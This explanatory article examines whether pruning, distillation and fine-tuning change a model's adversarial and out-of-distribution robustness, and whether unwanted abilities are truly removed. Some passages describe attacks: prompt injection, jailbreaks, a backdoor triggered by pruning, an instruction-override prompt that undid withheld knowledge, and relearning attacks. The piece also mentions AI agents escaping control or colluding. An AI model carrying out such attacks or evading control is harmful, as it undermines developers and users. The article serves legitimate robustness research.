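# Security and out-of-distribution robustness of pruned, distilled and task-specialised neural networks

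## What do pruning, distillation and specialisation remove from a network?

Model compression and model specialisation turn a large neural network into a smaller or narrower one before deployment. Pruning deletes parts of the network, distillation trains a small network to imitate a large one, and fine-tuning continues the training of a general network on data for one task. Each produces a narrowed model from an original model. Even when the two score equally well on the task, the narrowed model may be easier or harder for an attacker to fool, and it may fail on inputs that the original handled.

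A neural network consists of layers. Each layer takes the numbers that the previous layer produced (the activations), multiplies them by other numbers (the weights), sums the products and passes the sums through a simple non-linear function. Training adjusts the weights to lower a loss, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers. In a classifier, the last layer produces one score per class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. Language models work the same way, with the possible next words or word fragments as the classes. A network's capacity, a less precisely defined term, is how complicated a function it can represent, and it generally grows with the number of weights.

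Most people narrow models to save money, since a network with billions of weights needs a lot of memory and runs slowly. *Adversarial Pruning* (Piras, Pintor and colleagues, 2024), a survey of pruning methods, describes most parameters as fundamental for finding a good solution during training but superfluous afterwards. This applies to accuracy on ordinary test inputs, and the same weights may still matter when the network is attacked or given unusual inputs.

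### Pruning

Suppose a network has $p$ weights $\theta$, and someone wants a sparsity of $s$, meaning that pruning removes a share $s$ of them. In the formulation that Piras and colleagues give, the problem is to find a mask $m$ of zeros and ones that keeps at most $k = p(1-s)$ weights and still minimises the loss $L$ over the training examples:

$$\min_{\|m\|_0 \le k} \sum_i L(\theta \odot m,\, x_i,\, y_i)$$

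The symbol $\odot$ multiplies each weight by its entry in the mask $m$, and $\|m\|_0$ is the number of ones in $m$. A large network has too many possible masks to search them all, so practical methods score each weight and delete those with the lowest scores. Magnitude pruning, the simplest of these methods, scores each weight by its absolute value, $|W_{ij}|$, where $W_{ij}$ connects input $j$ to output $i$.

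A small weight can still matter a great deal if its input is large. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, therefore bring the input into the score. Their method, Wanda, uses

$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}| \cdot \|X_j\|_2$$

where $\|X_j\|_2$ is the norm of the $j$-th input activation (the square root of its summed squares) over a small sample of text, the calibration data. Take a unit with a weight of 0.2 on an activation of about 50 and a weight of 1 on an activation of about 1. Magnitude pruning deletes the first weight and loses a contribution of about 10, while Wanda deletes the second and loses about 1. Lopsided inputs of this sort are normal in large language models, where a few activations run about 100 times larger than the rest. Wanda also compares each weight only with the others that feed the same output, so every output unit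 loses the same share of its inputs.

Wanda preserved more accuracy than magnitude pruning when Sun and colleagues removed half the weights of LLaMA-7B, a seven-billion-parameter language model from Meta, without retraining it. Mean accuracy on seven tasks fell from 60.0% to 54.2% with Wanda and to 46.9% with magnitude pruning. In the 65-billion-parameter version, it fell from 67.0% to 66.7% with Wanda and to 62.7% with magnitude pruning, so the larger model apparently had more redundant weights.

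The calibration data were 128 passages of general web text. If an input activation stays near zero throughout that text, the formula gives every weight attached to it a score near zero, however much those weights matter on other text. Average accuracy on standard tasks would not reveal this effect. SparseGPT, which needs more computation and also adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for the deleted ones, depends on calibration data too. Under a simplifying approximation, its score reduces to the square of Wanda's, so the two methods tend to pick similar weights.

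These methods are all unstructured by default, meaning they zero individual low-scoring weights wherever they occur. Structured pruning removes whole neurons, filters or layers, which leaves a smaller network that ordinary hardware runs faster, but it usually reduces accuracy more or requires a lot of retraining. 2:4 sparsity is a compromise that zeroes two of every four consecutive weights, a pattern that some graphics chips can use to run faster. Developers often combine techniques. For example, *Bielik-Minitron-7B* (2026) describes a Polish language model made by structured pruning followed by distillation.

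### Distillation

Distillation keeps none of the original's weights as such. A large network, the teacher, labels a set of inputs with its output probabilities, and a small network, the student, learns to reproduce them. Kannangara and Dutta (2026), in *Do Student LLMs Inherit OOD Robustness?*, write the standard loss for an input $x$ with correct label $y$ in a form equivalent to

$$L = (1-a)\,\mathrm{CE}(y,\, p_S(x)) + a\,\mathrm{KL}(p_T(x)\,\|\,p_S(x))$$

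$p_T$ and $p_S$ are the probabilities from the teacher and the student. The cross-entropy CE is low when the student gives the correct label a high probability. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL measures how much the student's whole distribution differs from the teacher's, and is zero when they match. The number $a$, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two terms.

Much of the information a teacher network gives its student is in the probabilities it assigns to incorrect classes. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), who named distillation in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, point out that a classifier may give a picture of a BMW only a tiny probability of being a garbage truck, but a far larger one than of being a carrot. To make these ratios affect training, they divide the logits by a temperature $T > 1$ before the softmax, which flattens the probabilities. The student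 trains at the same temperature and runs at $T = 1$ afterwards.

"Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" tested distillation on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test set, and a smaller one trained in the ordinary way made 146. The same small network made 74 when trained to match the large one's outputs at a temperature of 20.

The experimenters then removed every 3 from the student's training inputs. The student made 206 errors on the test set, 133 of them on its 1,010 threes, and most of the errors arose because the bias for the class "3" was too low. With that bias raised, the student got 98.6% of the threes right without having trained on one. A student can therefore learn more than its training inputs contain, because the teacher's probabilities for other digits carry information about threes. The result somewhat overstates how well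 distillation works, because the experimenters chose the correction by its effect on the test set, and someone who did not know that threes were missing would have no reason to look for it. When the training inputs contained only 7s and 8s, the error rate was 47.3%, and it was still 13.2% after a similar correction.

### Specialisation

Fine-tuning starts from the original network's weights and lowers the loss on examples of one task. It deletes no weights, but it can change any of them, and the plain fine-tuning loss doesn't penalise getting worse at anything outside the task data. Pruning can also specialise a network if the calibration data come from one task, because weights with little effect on that task are then removed first. This separates skills only crudely, since they tend to be spread across a network and to share weights.

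In the same paper, Hinton and colleagues proposed an early version of specialisation, in which copies of a general image classifier are each trained further on one group of easily confused classes, such as types of mushroom. All other classes are merged into a single "dustbin" class. Half of each specialist's training examples came from outside its group, to limit overfitting. A mushroom specialist has as many internal layers as the original classifier, but it has no separate outputs for classes outside its group, such as bridges and cars.

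### Failure when an attacker chooses the input

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered slightly, and on purpose, so that the model gets it wrong. For a model with weights $\theta$, a correctly classified input $x$ and a label $y$, the attacker looks for the perturbation $d$, of norm at most $e$, that maximises the loss:

$$\max_{\|d\| \le e} L(\theta,\, x + d,\, y)$$

The attack succeeds if the class changes. A common limit for images is 8/255 in the maximum norm, which lets the attacker change each colour value of each pixel by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. The limit is part of the threat model, a statement of what the attacker knows, controls and wants. A white-box attacker has the weights, and a black-box attacker can only send inputs and read outputs. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the model gets right. Robust accuracy is the share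 it gets right when the attacker can alter each input within the limit.

Projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard white-box attack, computes how the loss changes with each pixel and alters the image slightly to raise the loss. If the altered image is outside the permitted distance from the original, PGD moves it back to the nearest permitted point. It repeats this for a set number of steps, often starting from a random point near the original image.

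Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, turned the attack into a defence. In adversarial training, PGD makes fresh adversarial examples against the current network at each step, and the network then trains on those:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|d\| \le e} L(\theta,\, x + d,\, y) \Big]$$

On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the adversarially trained network reached 87.3% clean accuracy, compared with 95.2% for the same design with ordinary training. Its accuracy fell to 56.1% against a single-step attack, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty. Because stronger attacks lowered the same network's accuracy, any measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on the true one.

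*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) re-tested more than 50 published models and showed how inaccurate such measurements can be. Its test suite, AutoAttack, combines two self-adjusting versions of PGD with two attacks of a different design, one of which (Square Attack) uses only the model's outputs. AutoAttack needs no manual tuning, and an input counts as robustly classified only if all four attacks fail on it.

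AutoAttack cut the reported robust accuracy of 13 models by more than 10%. One cause was overconfidence: when a model gives the correct class a probability very close to 1, the gradient of the cross-entropy rounds to zero. This leaves PGD without a search direction, although adversarial examples may lie close by. On one such defence, dividing the logits by a constant made PGD work again without changing any of the model's decisions. Narrowing can also alter the scale of the logits, so if a narrowed model appears more robust than the original under PGD alone, the gain could be an artefact. Distillation at a high temperature is a likely case, because running the student at $T = 1$ afterwards sharpens its probabilities.

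Adversarially robust networks tend to be less accurate on clean (unperturbed) images even before they are pruned, distilled or specialised. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained image classifiers with ordinary ones. Where results were available for an ordinary model with exactly the same architecture, the robust models' clean accuracy was 4 to 14 percentage points lower on average, depending on the dataset and the attack limit. On CIFAR-10, the model most robust to perturbations of 8/255 had 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy, while the best ordinary model had 99.5% clean accuracy.

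A small perturbation is harder to define for text, so researchers who attack language models usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the behaviour the attacker wants. A jailbreak is a prompt written to get harmful help that the developer trained the model to refuse. Prompt injection hides instructions in material the model processes, such as a web page it has to summarise, to replace the model's assigned task.

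### Failure when the data change

Nobody needs to attack a model for it to fail. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different source than the data used to build the model, and Kannangara and Dutta measure OOD robustness as plain average accuracy on such a source:

$$\phi(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim P_{\mathrm{OOD}}} \big[ \mathbf{1}[f_\theta(x) = y] \big]$$

The bracket is 1 when the model's answer $f_\theta(x)$ is right and 0 otherwise. They count as OOD only what differs from the data at every stage of training. That is too strict for a narrowed model, where the interesting inputs are often ones that the original trained on and that the fine-tuning, distillation or calibration data left out. Several quite different things go under the name:

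- Corruption damages a familiar input, for instance with blur, noise or typing errors, and leaves its correct label alone.
- A new domain brings the same task with different material, such as sketches in place of photographs, or medical notes in place of news.
- A spurious correlation is a cue that goes with the right answer in the training data without determining it. If most training pictures of cows show grass, a classifier can score well by detecting grass, until somebody photographs a cow on a beach.
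- An off-task request asks for something else altogether, as when a user asks a translation model for medical advice. Accuracy on the assigned task is then undefined, and the right output may be a refusal.

Average failure under shift depends on all the inputs a new source supplies, while worst-case failure under attack depends on the most damaging input an opponent can find within reach. Good average accuracy is therefore weak evidence of worst-case robustness. For example, Mądry and colleagues had an ordinary MNIST network whose accuracy fell from 99.2% on clean images to 6.4% under a single-step attack. Narrowing a network could easily improve one kind of robustness while worsening the other. If pruning deletes a detector for a faint texture that attackers had been able to exploit, the network becomes harder to fool but may also lose the one cue that still worked on foggy photographs.

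### What an attacker can reach

The attack surface is the set of all points at which an attacker can influence or exploit a model. A narrowed model has the ordinary ones and some that narrowing adds:

- the inputs it receives in use, including documents that other people wrote;
- its weights, or at least its outputs, and also the original model, which is often public and can serve as a practice target;
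- the data behind it, meaning the original's training data, the teacher's outputs, the fine-tuning examples and the calibration sample;
- the narrowing step and the platforms that distribute models, since, as Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Weights, More Problems*, showed, an attacker can publish a language model that looks harmless until a user prunes it.

The attack by Egashira and colleagues plants a kind of backdoor, a behaviour that stays hidden until a chosen trigger occurs, and uses pruning as the trigger.

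### Less to exploit, or less in reserve

Safety, as well as cost, is an argument for narrow systems. In *A case for specialisation in non-human entities*, El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine (2025) argue that more parameters make it harder to protect private training data and to filter out poisoned examples. They also argue that general models need mixed web data, in which malicious material is hard to spot, and that a longer input window gives attackers more room for jailbreaks. They add, from software engineering, that a component with one well-defined job needs few privileges, so an attacker who takes it over can do only limited damage.

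These are mostly arguments from theory and from other fields, and they support some kinds of narrowing better than others. The paper defines a system as specialised if outside users can ask it for only a few tasks, so a model with trillions of parameters can qualify. The argument about privileges supports restricting what a model may do and access, but it gives no particular reason to delete half of the model's weights.

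In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue that an AI agent needs intelligence, goals and the means to act in order to escape human control, and that limiting any one of these removes most of the danger. Training on a limited dataset for one task, or distilling a narrow model from a general one, would limit the intelligence. They concede that some risk remains, including collusion between narrow systems, and suggest restricting a narrow agent's actions as well. The proposal works only to the extent that narrowing removes the unwanted knowledge, which needs testing in each case.

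This suggests that a narrowed model should be safer, because it has fewer features to manipulate, fewer skills to misuse and fewer privileges to steal. But it could about as plausibly be less safe, because weights that look redundant on ordinary inputs may be needed when an input is strange or hostile. Mądry and colleagues found that very small networks could not learn anything useful under adversarial training. El-Mhamdi and colleagues themselves warn of over-specialisation, or hypertelia in biology, in which a tool adapted too closely to one setting stops working outside it. Both expectations could hold for the same model. An injected instruction can do little with a translation model that has no internet access, but that model may still garble a dialect that the original translated correctly.

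## Does narrowing a network to one task remove its other abilities?

Narrowing a model shrinks its attack surface only if the unwanted abilities are gone. A model can fail every test of an ability while its weights still hold most of what it needs to perform it. An attacker who can only send prompts may never recover the ability, but one who has downloaded the weights can try to restore it with a little more training. Researchers therefore test for removal by briefly retraining the model. If it picks up the ability much faster than a model that never had it, part of the ability must have survived.

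### Training a narrow model from scratch

The obvious way to avoid unwanted abilities is not to teach them. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, tried this on an artificial task called compositional multitask sparse parity. Each input is a string of zeros and ones, divided into control bits and task bits. Each control bit stands for one subtask, which is to determine whether a particular small set of task bits contains an odd or even number of ones. When several control bits are on, they form a composite subtask, and the network has to give the parity of all their task bits together.

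The training experiment used four simple subtasks of four bits each and a composite of all four, which covered 16 of the 64 task bits. Forty networks with two hidden layers trained on an equal mixture of all five tasks, and 27 of them learned the composite within two billion examples, most of those within 200 million. Another forty trained on the composite alone, and none learned it within two billion examples, even though all of their examples were composite, compared with a fifth of those in the mixture.

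The simple subtasks probably help because a network that already computes the four small parities in its first layer only has to combine four values in its second, which is far easier than finding a 16-bit parity directly. This can't be the whole explanation, because 19 of 40 networks with a single hidden layer also learned the composite from the mixture, but more slowly, and they have no second layer to combine the parities.

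If real skills depend on each other like this, a developer who wants a strong narrow model may have to train a broad one and cut it down afterwards. Michaud and colleagues call their task contrived and point out that self-driving cars work without being trained on a broad corpus of text. Parity is also notoriously hard for neural networks to learn, so the all-or-nothing result probably exaggerates the effect for ordinary tasks.

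### Pruning away the unwanted skill

The same task is good for testing pruning because the experimenters know exactly which skills the network has. Michaud and colleagues trained networks on two separate families of subtasks, each with three simple subtasks of three bits and one composite of all three. They then pruned neurons to preserve performance on the first composite and checked whether the networks had lost the ability to do the second.

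To decide what to delete, they removed each neuron in turn and measured the effect on the wanted task. If $\theta_{-g}$ stands for the weights with neuron $g$ removed, and $D_N$ for the data of the wanted (narrow) task, the neuron's ablation score is

$$s_g = \Big| \, \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_N} \big[ L(\theta, x, y) - L(\theta_{-g}, x, y) \big] \Big|$$

Pruning removes the neurons with the lowest scores first. Unlike the magnitude score, this score directly measures how much removing a neuron harms the wanted task, so targeted pruning should work well here.

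Accuracy on the wanted composite fell quickly as the experimenters pruned neurons, but 1,000 steps of further training often restored it. That is too little training to learn a composite from scratch, so part of the mechanism must have remained. The unwanted composite often recovered too, at least partly, even when the experimenters had pruned as much as the wanted one could tolerate.

How much of the removed ability returned depended heavily on the random seed, which sets a network's starting weights. In some networks, pruning for one composite task permanently removed the other, while in others the two were too entangled to separate. One successful removal therefore doesn't show that the same method will work on another network, even one with the same design and training data.

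What did work on the toy task was to reorganise the network before pruning it. Michaud and colleagues trained it further on the wanted composite alone, with an added penalty called the group lasso:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_N}\big[L(\theta, x, y)\big] + \lambda \sum_{g} \sqrt{\sum_{i \in g} \theta_i^2}$$

Each group $g$ holds all the weights into and out of one neuron, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Because of the square root, the pressure on a neuron doesn't fade as its weights shrink, so the penalty drives whole neurons to zero instead of shrinking them all slightly. A neuron that serves only the unwanted skill adds to the penalty without improving performance on the task. After 10,000 steps with this penalty, the network tolerated much heavier pruning, and the unwanted composite did not come back at any sparsity.

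### Why skills share neurons

The ordinary training loss does not reward a network for keeping each skill in its own neurons. Michaud and colleagues examined ablation scores across all the subtasks and found neurons that mattered for most of them, including subtasks from different families. This is a distributed representation, in which each skill uses many neurons and shares them with other skills.

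Superposition is one proposed reason why narrowing a network may not fully remove its other abilities. According to this hypothesis, a network has to represent more features than it has neurons, so it assigns them overlapping directions in activation space. Suppose a layer has two neurons and three features placed 120 degrees apart: A at $(1, 0)$, B at $(-0.5, 0.87)$ and C at $(-0.5, -0.87)$. If the target task needs only A, the second neuron looks useless and pruning deletes it. B and C then both appear as $-0.5$ on the remaining neuron. This value no longer distinguishes B from C, but it still indicates that one of them is present, and retraining can build on that.

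Whether pruning can remove one ability without harming others may also depend on the kind of ability. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that pruning the weights most involved in harmful answers reduced those answers much faster than it reduced factual accuracy. Pruning the weights behind trivia answers reduced both roughly in proportion. The pattern held in three language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. Pruning can therefore sometimes isolate an ability, but broad factual knowledge looks like a hard case. Dangerous knowledge may be closer to trivia in this respect than to a habit of answering harmful requests.

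### Larger networks and real tasks

Michaud and colleagues also compared ways of making small specialist networks on less artificial tasks. On MNIST, the goal was to classify only the even digits with at least 97% accuracy. They started from a network with two hidden layers of 1,200 neurons and either pruned it or distilled it into a smaller one. At a given size, pruning needed fewer training examples than distillation or training from scratch. Pruning also reached the target accuracy with smaller networks, whereas the other methods could not reliably do so with fewer than 25 hidden neurons.

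The other test used Llama-3.2-1B, a one-billion-parameter language model from Meta, with Python code as the wanted task. Pruning raised the loss sharply, but a modest amount of further training on Python repaired the damage. For a given size and amount of data, the pruned models did much better than students distilled from a larger Llama model. The comparison counts only the new data, not the data used to train the original model, which is fair for a developer who already has a general model. Pruning probably needs little new data because the pruned network keeps the original's weights, but those weights may also carry the abilities that the developer meant to remove.

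Targeting the pruning made surprisingly little difference. One model lost half its neurons and a fifth of its residual stream (the running vector that each layer reads from and adds to) to targeted pruning, and returned to the original's loss of about 1.3 after 5,365 training steps. A model pruned at random to the same degree had a loss of 1.301 at that point. Michaud and colleagues take this as a sign that Llama has no neat division between Python neurons and other neurons.

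That reading is plausible, but the scores were also poor. Removing every component separately would have taken too long, so the experimenters used gradients to estimate the effect of removing each one. On a logarithmic scale, the estimates correlated at 0.80 with the true effects for neurons, but at only 0.05 for dimensions of the residual stream. Targeted pruning of the residual stream was therefore close to random.

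Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test the MNIST and Python models outside their intended tasks. Their results for these models therefore show how efficiently a skill can be kept, but not whether the Python model could still write a recipe or explain a disease. They also note that their pruning method was simple and a better one might separate skills more cleanly.

### What a customised model can still do

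In *Pruning General Large Language Models into Customized Expert Models*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured abilities outside the target. Their method, Cus-Prun, defines a specialist by its language, subject area and type of task. For each of these, it runs the model on matching documents and finds the neurons whose removal barely changes a layer's output. It deletes only the neurons that are irrelevant to all three. A German question-answering model for schools would therefore keep a neuron used for German cookery texts if that neuron matters for German in general.

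The table gives results for Llama3-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model, after Cus-Prun removed 25% of its parameters to specialise it for one language at a time. The general score averages three English tests: one of science questions, one of school mathematics, and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects. The percentages are the share of the original score that remained after pruning.

| Pruned for | Target-language score | General score in English |
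|---|---|---|
| German | 48.8 → 41.2 (84%) | 64.1 → 51.6 (80%) |
| Chinese | 56.6 → 48.2 (85%) | 64.1 → 45.2 (71%) |
| Thai | 38.4 → 29.8 (78%) | 64.1 → 47.5 (74%) |

The pruning was somewhat selective. In the Chinese model, the score for mathematics in English fell from 58.3 to 25.7, while the score for mathematics in Chinese fell only from 43.6 to 36.0. But all three models kept most of their general ability, and the gap between the abilities Cus-Prun was meant to keep and those it kept unintentionally was small. English is also an imperfect example of an unwanted ability, because Zhao and colleagues used English versions of the target tasks when choosing neurons.

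More aggressive pruning didn't much widen the gap between specialist and general performance. With 45% of the parameters removed, the model's MMLU score fell from 63.1 to 48.4, and its average on the specialist tasks fell from 59.7 to 50.6. At a similar sparsity, ShortGPT, which deletes whole layers, reduced the MMLU score to 7.9 but also reduced the specialist average to 10.2, so neither method produced a model that was good only at the specialist tasks.

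Zhao and colleagues wanted to preserve general abilities and counted it as a success when those abilities survived pruning. For someone who prunes a model to make it safer, their survival is a problem, and the scores may understate it. The models were tested straight after pruning, with no retraining, and an attacker with the weights could try to recover more of their abilities. Zhao and colleagues leave open how well their pruned models respond to further training.

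### Distilling into fresh weights

If the problem with pruning is that the network keeps the original's weights, a student with new random weights might avoid it. The best evidence for this comes from research on unlearning, which trains a model to fail on chosen material (the forget set) while doing well on everything else (the retain set). Unlearning alone is often shallow. *Unlearning Imperative* (2025), a review, cites Deeb and Roger's finding that fine-tuning could restore up to 88% of the accuracy a model had before unlearning.

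In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested why this happens. They trained a language model with 100 million parameters on English and Korean, and an "oracle" of the same design on English only. They then trained the bilingual model to match the oracle's output probabilities on text in both languages, until the two models' outputs were almost indistinguishable. This is about the best result unlearning could achieve, judged by outputs.

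Then they fine-tuned both models on Korean for 500 steps, at ten different learning rates, and recorded the fastest relearning. The bilingual model regained Korean much faster than the oracle learned it. A third network, trained from random weights to match the oracle, learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle did. The result was similar in a model trained on arithmetic, with multiplication and division as the forget set. Two models can therefore agree on essentially every tested output and still differ in which abilities an attacker can restore, so no test of ordinary behaviour can establish that an ability is gone.

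A developer who wants to remove an ability doesn't usually have an oracle, so Lee and colleagues instead used models that had gone through ordinary unlearning as teachers and distilled them into fresh students of the same size. One unlearning method, which pushes the model's predictions on the forget set towards uniform guessing, cut accuracy on multiplication and division from about 87% to 1.3%, and on addition and subtraction from 87.5% to about 80%. The students relearned the forgotten skill substantially more slowly than their teachers, and in some cases nearly as slowly as a model that had never seen the forget set. Distillation helped less when the teacher was worse, as with a method that left 6.8% accuracy on the forgotten arithmetic and only 62% on the rest.

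The unlearning step is essential because a teacher can pass on an ability through its outputs on other inputs. Hinton and colleagues withheld all examples of the digit 3 from their student, but it still learned to recognise the digit from the teacher's outputs on other digits. Training a student from fresh weights removes only the abilities that the teacher's outputs don't convey. Distilling an ordinary general model on data for one task may leave out many abilities, but it isn't guaranteed to leave out any particular one.

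Training a student from nothing is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model's weights and then repairing them by distillation. Their method, UNDO, starts the student from

$$\theta_{\text{student}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N$$

where $N$ is random noise and $\beta$ sets its scale. At $\alpha = 0$ the student is simply the unlearned model, and at $\alpha = \beta = 1$ it is a fresh network. Larger values of $\alpha$ made relearning slower and repair more costly. At its strongest, UNDO matched the robustness of retraining on perfectly filtered data for 60–80% of the computation.

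These successes were on small models trained for the purpose. On Gemma-2-2B, a two-billion-parameter model from Google, UNDO slowed the relearning of hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge. But at $\alpha = 0.25$ the model's MMLU accuracy fell from 55% to 49%, and other methods had a similar trade-off between robustness and general ability. At $\alpha = 0.6$, the value that had worked well on the toy tasks, accuracy recovered only to 25%, the same as guessing on four-option questions.

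Lee and colleagues blame too little training, and they may well be right. They distilled on 300 million tokens (words or word fragments), or 0.015% of Gemma's original training data, whereas the toy models needed 20–35% of theirs at that noise level. The same share for Gemma would be 400 to 700 billion tokens. A large company could afford this, but the small experiments don't establish that it would work. The students were also as large as their teachers, so the experiments don't show what happens when distillation also shrinks the model.

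### Later tests of durable removal

Later work has mostly tested related methods, using attacks of very different strength. *DUET* (2026) uses a prompt to make a model withhold information about Harry Potter, then trains a student model to behave the same way without the prompt. On 500 questions, the prompt cut the original model's score on the withheld material from 39.99 to 4.52, but an instruction to ignore earlier instructions raised it back to 37.62. The same attack raised the distilled model's score only from 5.98 to 7.27. Distillation clearly helped against this attack, but the bilingual model of Lee and colleagues shows that an ability can be missing from a model's answers and still return with retraining.

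Unlearning alone leaves a model highly vulnerable to retraining, which can restore what was removed. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) found that one epoch of fine-tuning (a single pass through the data) restored far more of the forgotten text than a model that had never seen the text learned in one epoch.

Durable removal may not always need fresh weights. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) compared 50 unlearning runs and found that fine-tuning mostly reversed forgetting that had reduced general performance. Forgetting achieved before the loss on the retain set had risen by 0.1% tended to last. Sufficiently precise unlearning might therefore remove abilities durably from the original weights. However, *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) found that some recovery was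 still possible after CIR alone, and that also acting on minor components of the model's internal representations reduced it further. *SHRED* (2026), which distils a model into itself, also claims resistance to relearning. This is in tension with the oracle experiment, where training the old weights to match the right outputs was not enough for durable removal.

Developers can also separate a model's abilities during training. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) trained a model with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia and confined what it learned from biology articles to a set of weights that the developer could later remove. Attackers needed 92 million tokens of biology text to restore the model's baseline performance on the subject, compared with 13 million after a standard unlearning method and 85 to 92 million for models trained on filtered data. The method slowed the learning of general knowledge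 by 6%. The developer must also decide before training which abilities to remove, so the method cannot help someone who downloads a finished general model and wants to narrow it.

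## Does resisting adversarial inputs require spare capacity?

Weights that a network doesn't need for ordinary inputs might still help it resist adversarial ones. The mathematical argument for this is that a network with few parameters can fit noisy training data only if its output changes sharply between nearby points, and adversarial examples exploit sharp changes. The argument relies on assumptions that real networks only partly meet.

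### Smoothness and the number of parameters

The Lipschitz constant of a function is the greatest change in its output per unit change in its input:

$$\mathrm{Lip}(f) = \sup_{x \neq x'} \frac{|f(x) - f(x')|}{\|x - x'\|_2}$$

Suppose a network has a single output, positive for cats and negative for dogs. If its Lipschitz constant is 2 and its output for a photograph is 0.5, an attacker has to move the image a distance of at least 0.25 to change the answer. With a constant of 20, a distance of 0.025 might be enough, but it might not be, because the steepest part of the function may be far from any real photograph.

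Fitting $n$ data points takes roughly $n$ parameters. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that fitting them smoothly can take many more. Their law of robustness concerns a network with $p$ parameters and $n$ training points in $d$ dimensions, with labels that contain some noise. With high probability, every such network whose mean squared error on the training data is below the noise level satisfies

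$$\mathrm{Lip}(f) \ge \tilde{\Omega}\left(\frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}\right)$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the noise level, the part of the variation in the labels that the inputs can't predict, and $\epsilon$ is how far the training error falls below it. $\tilde{\Omega}$ means "at least of this order", ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. A network with about $n$ parameters that fits the noise therefore has a Lipschitz constant of at least order $\sqrt{d}$. The bound falls to a constant only when the network has about $nd$ parameters.

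The theorem has several assumptions:

- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, meaning that the values of any smooth function cluster tightly around their average, and more tightly in higher dimensions. Gaussian data and points spread evenly over a sphere have this property, and the theorem also covers mixtures of such distributions.
- The labels contain some noise.
- A small change in the parameters changes the function by a limited amount, and no parameter is astronomically large.

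The proof starts with one function $f$ with Lipschitz constant $L$, chosen before anyone sees the data. The labels are random, either +1 or −1. Because of isoperimetry, $f$ can't be close to +1 on a large share of the inputs and close to −1 on another large share, so it must be close to at least one of the two values with probability at most about $\exp(-d/L^2)$. If both labels are common in the data, the chance that $f$ matches all $n$ labels is at most about $\exp(-nd/L^2)$.

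A network with $p$ parameters can represent about $\exp(p)$ noticeably different functions, again ignoring logarithmic factors, and one of them might fit by luck. The chance that any of them fits is at most about $\exp(p - nd/L^2)$, which is tiny unless $L^2$ is at least of order $nd/p$.

Bubeck and Sellke also describe functions that come close to the bound. With $n(d+1)$ parameters, one can store every training point with its label and put a smooth bump at each point, with its height set by the label. With fewer parameters, one can first project the data onto $p/n$ dimensions, but this brings the points closer together, so the function has to be steeper to give neighbours different labels.

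The law also applies to pruned and distilled networks. In a version for sparse networks, the number of non-zero weights replaces $p$, up to a logarithmic factor, so the choice of which weights to keep has little effect on the bound. Distilling from a large teacher improves the student's bound by at most a factor logarithmic in the teacher's size.

### A worked example

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, each with 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 colour values, so $nd$ is about 154 million. Ignoring constants, the lower bound $\sqrt{nd/p}$ is 1 for a network with 154 million weights, about 3.2 for one with 15.4 million and 10 for one with 1.54 million. Removing 90% of a network's weights multiplies the bound by $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2, whatever the original size, while removing half multiplies it by only about 1.4.

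This is a scaling argument and can't predict what will happen to a particular network. In one version of the theorem, the constants lower the bound by another factor of 100, which makes the guaranteed minimum for CIFAR-10 too small to rule anything out.

The dimension is also uncertain. Neighbouring pixels are closely related, so natural images vary in far fewer than 3,072 independent ways. If their effective dimension were 100, $nd$ would be 5 million. A network with 80 million weights could then lose 90% of them and still have 8 million, which is more than $nd$.

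### What the law leaves open

The law only applies to networks that fit the noise in their training labels. A developer can avoid fitting that noise by stopping training early, and pruning may also make a network worse at reproducing mislabelled examples. The smaller network could then be no steeper than the original.

A trained network can also be less smooth than the law permits. If the original network's Lipschitz constant is well above its lower bound, pruning can raise the bound and still leave a smoother network. In the extreme case, deleting every weight makes the output constant, which reduces the Lipschitz constant to zero but leaves the network useless as a classifier. Multiplying all of a classifier's outputs by ten makes its Lipschitz constant ten times larger without changing any decisions. Robust accuracy depends on both the slope near real inputs and how far the outputs there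 are from the decision boundary.

Real images may not satisfy isoperimetry either. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2023) drops this assumption and proves a weaker bound of order $\sqrt{n/p}$ for any data in a bounded region. This bound also holds for the maximum norm, the usual limit in image attacks, whereas Bubeck and Sellke proved theirs for Euclidean distance. Removing 90% of the weights still raises the bound by a factor of 3.2. However, the bound falls to a constant at about $n$ parameters, which for CIFAR-10 is 50,000, compared with 154 million for Bubeck and Sellke's bound. Wu and colleagues suggest that moderately large networks may therefore be enough, and mention that networks with a million parameters can fit CIFAR-10 robustly. They acknowledge that having enough parameters is necessary for a smooth fit but doesn't guarantee one.

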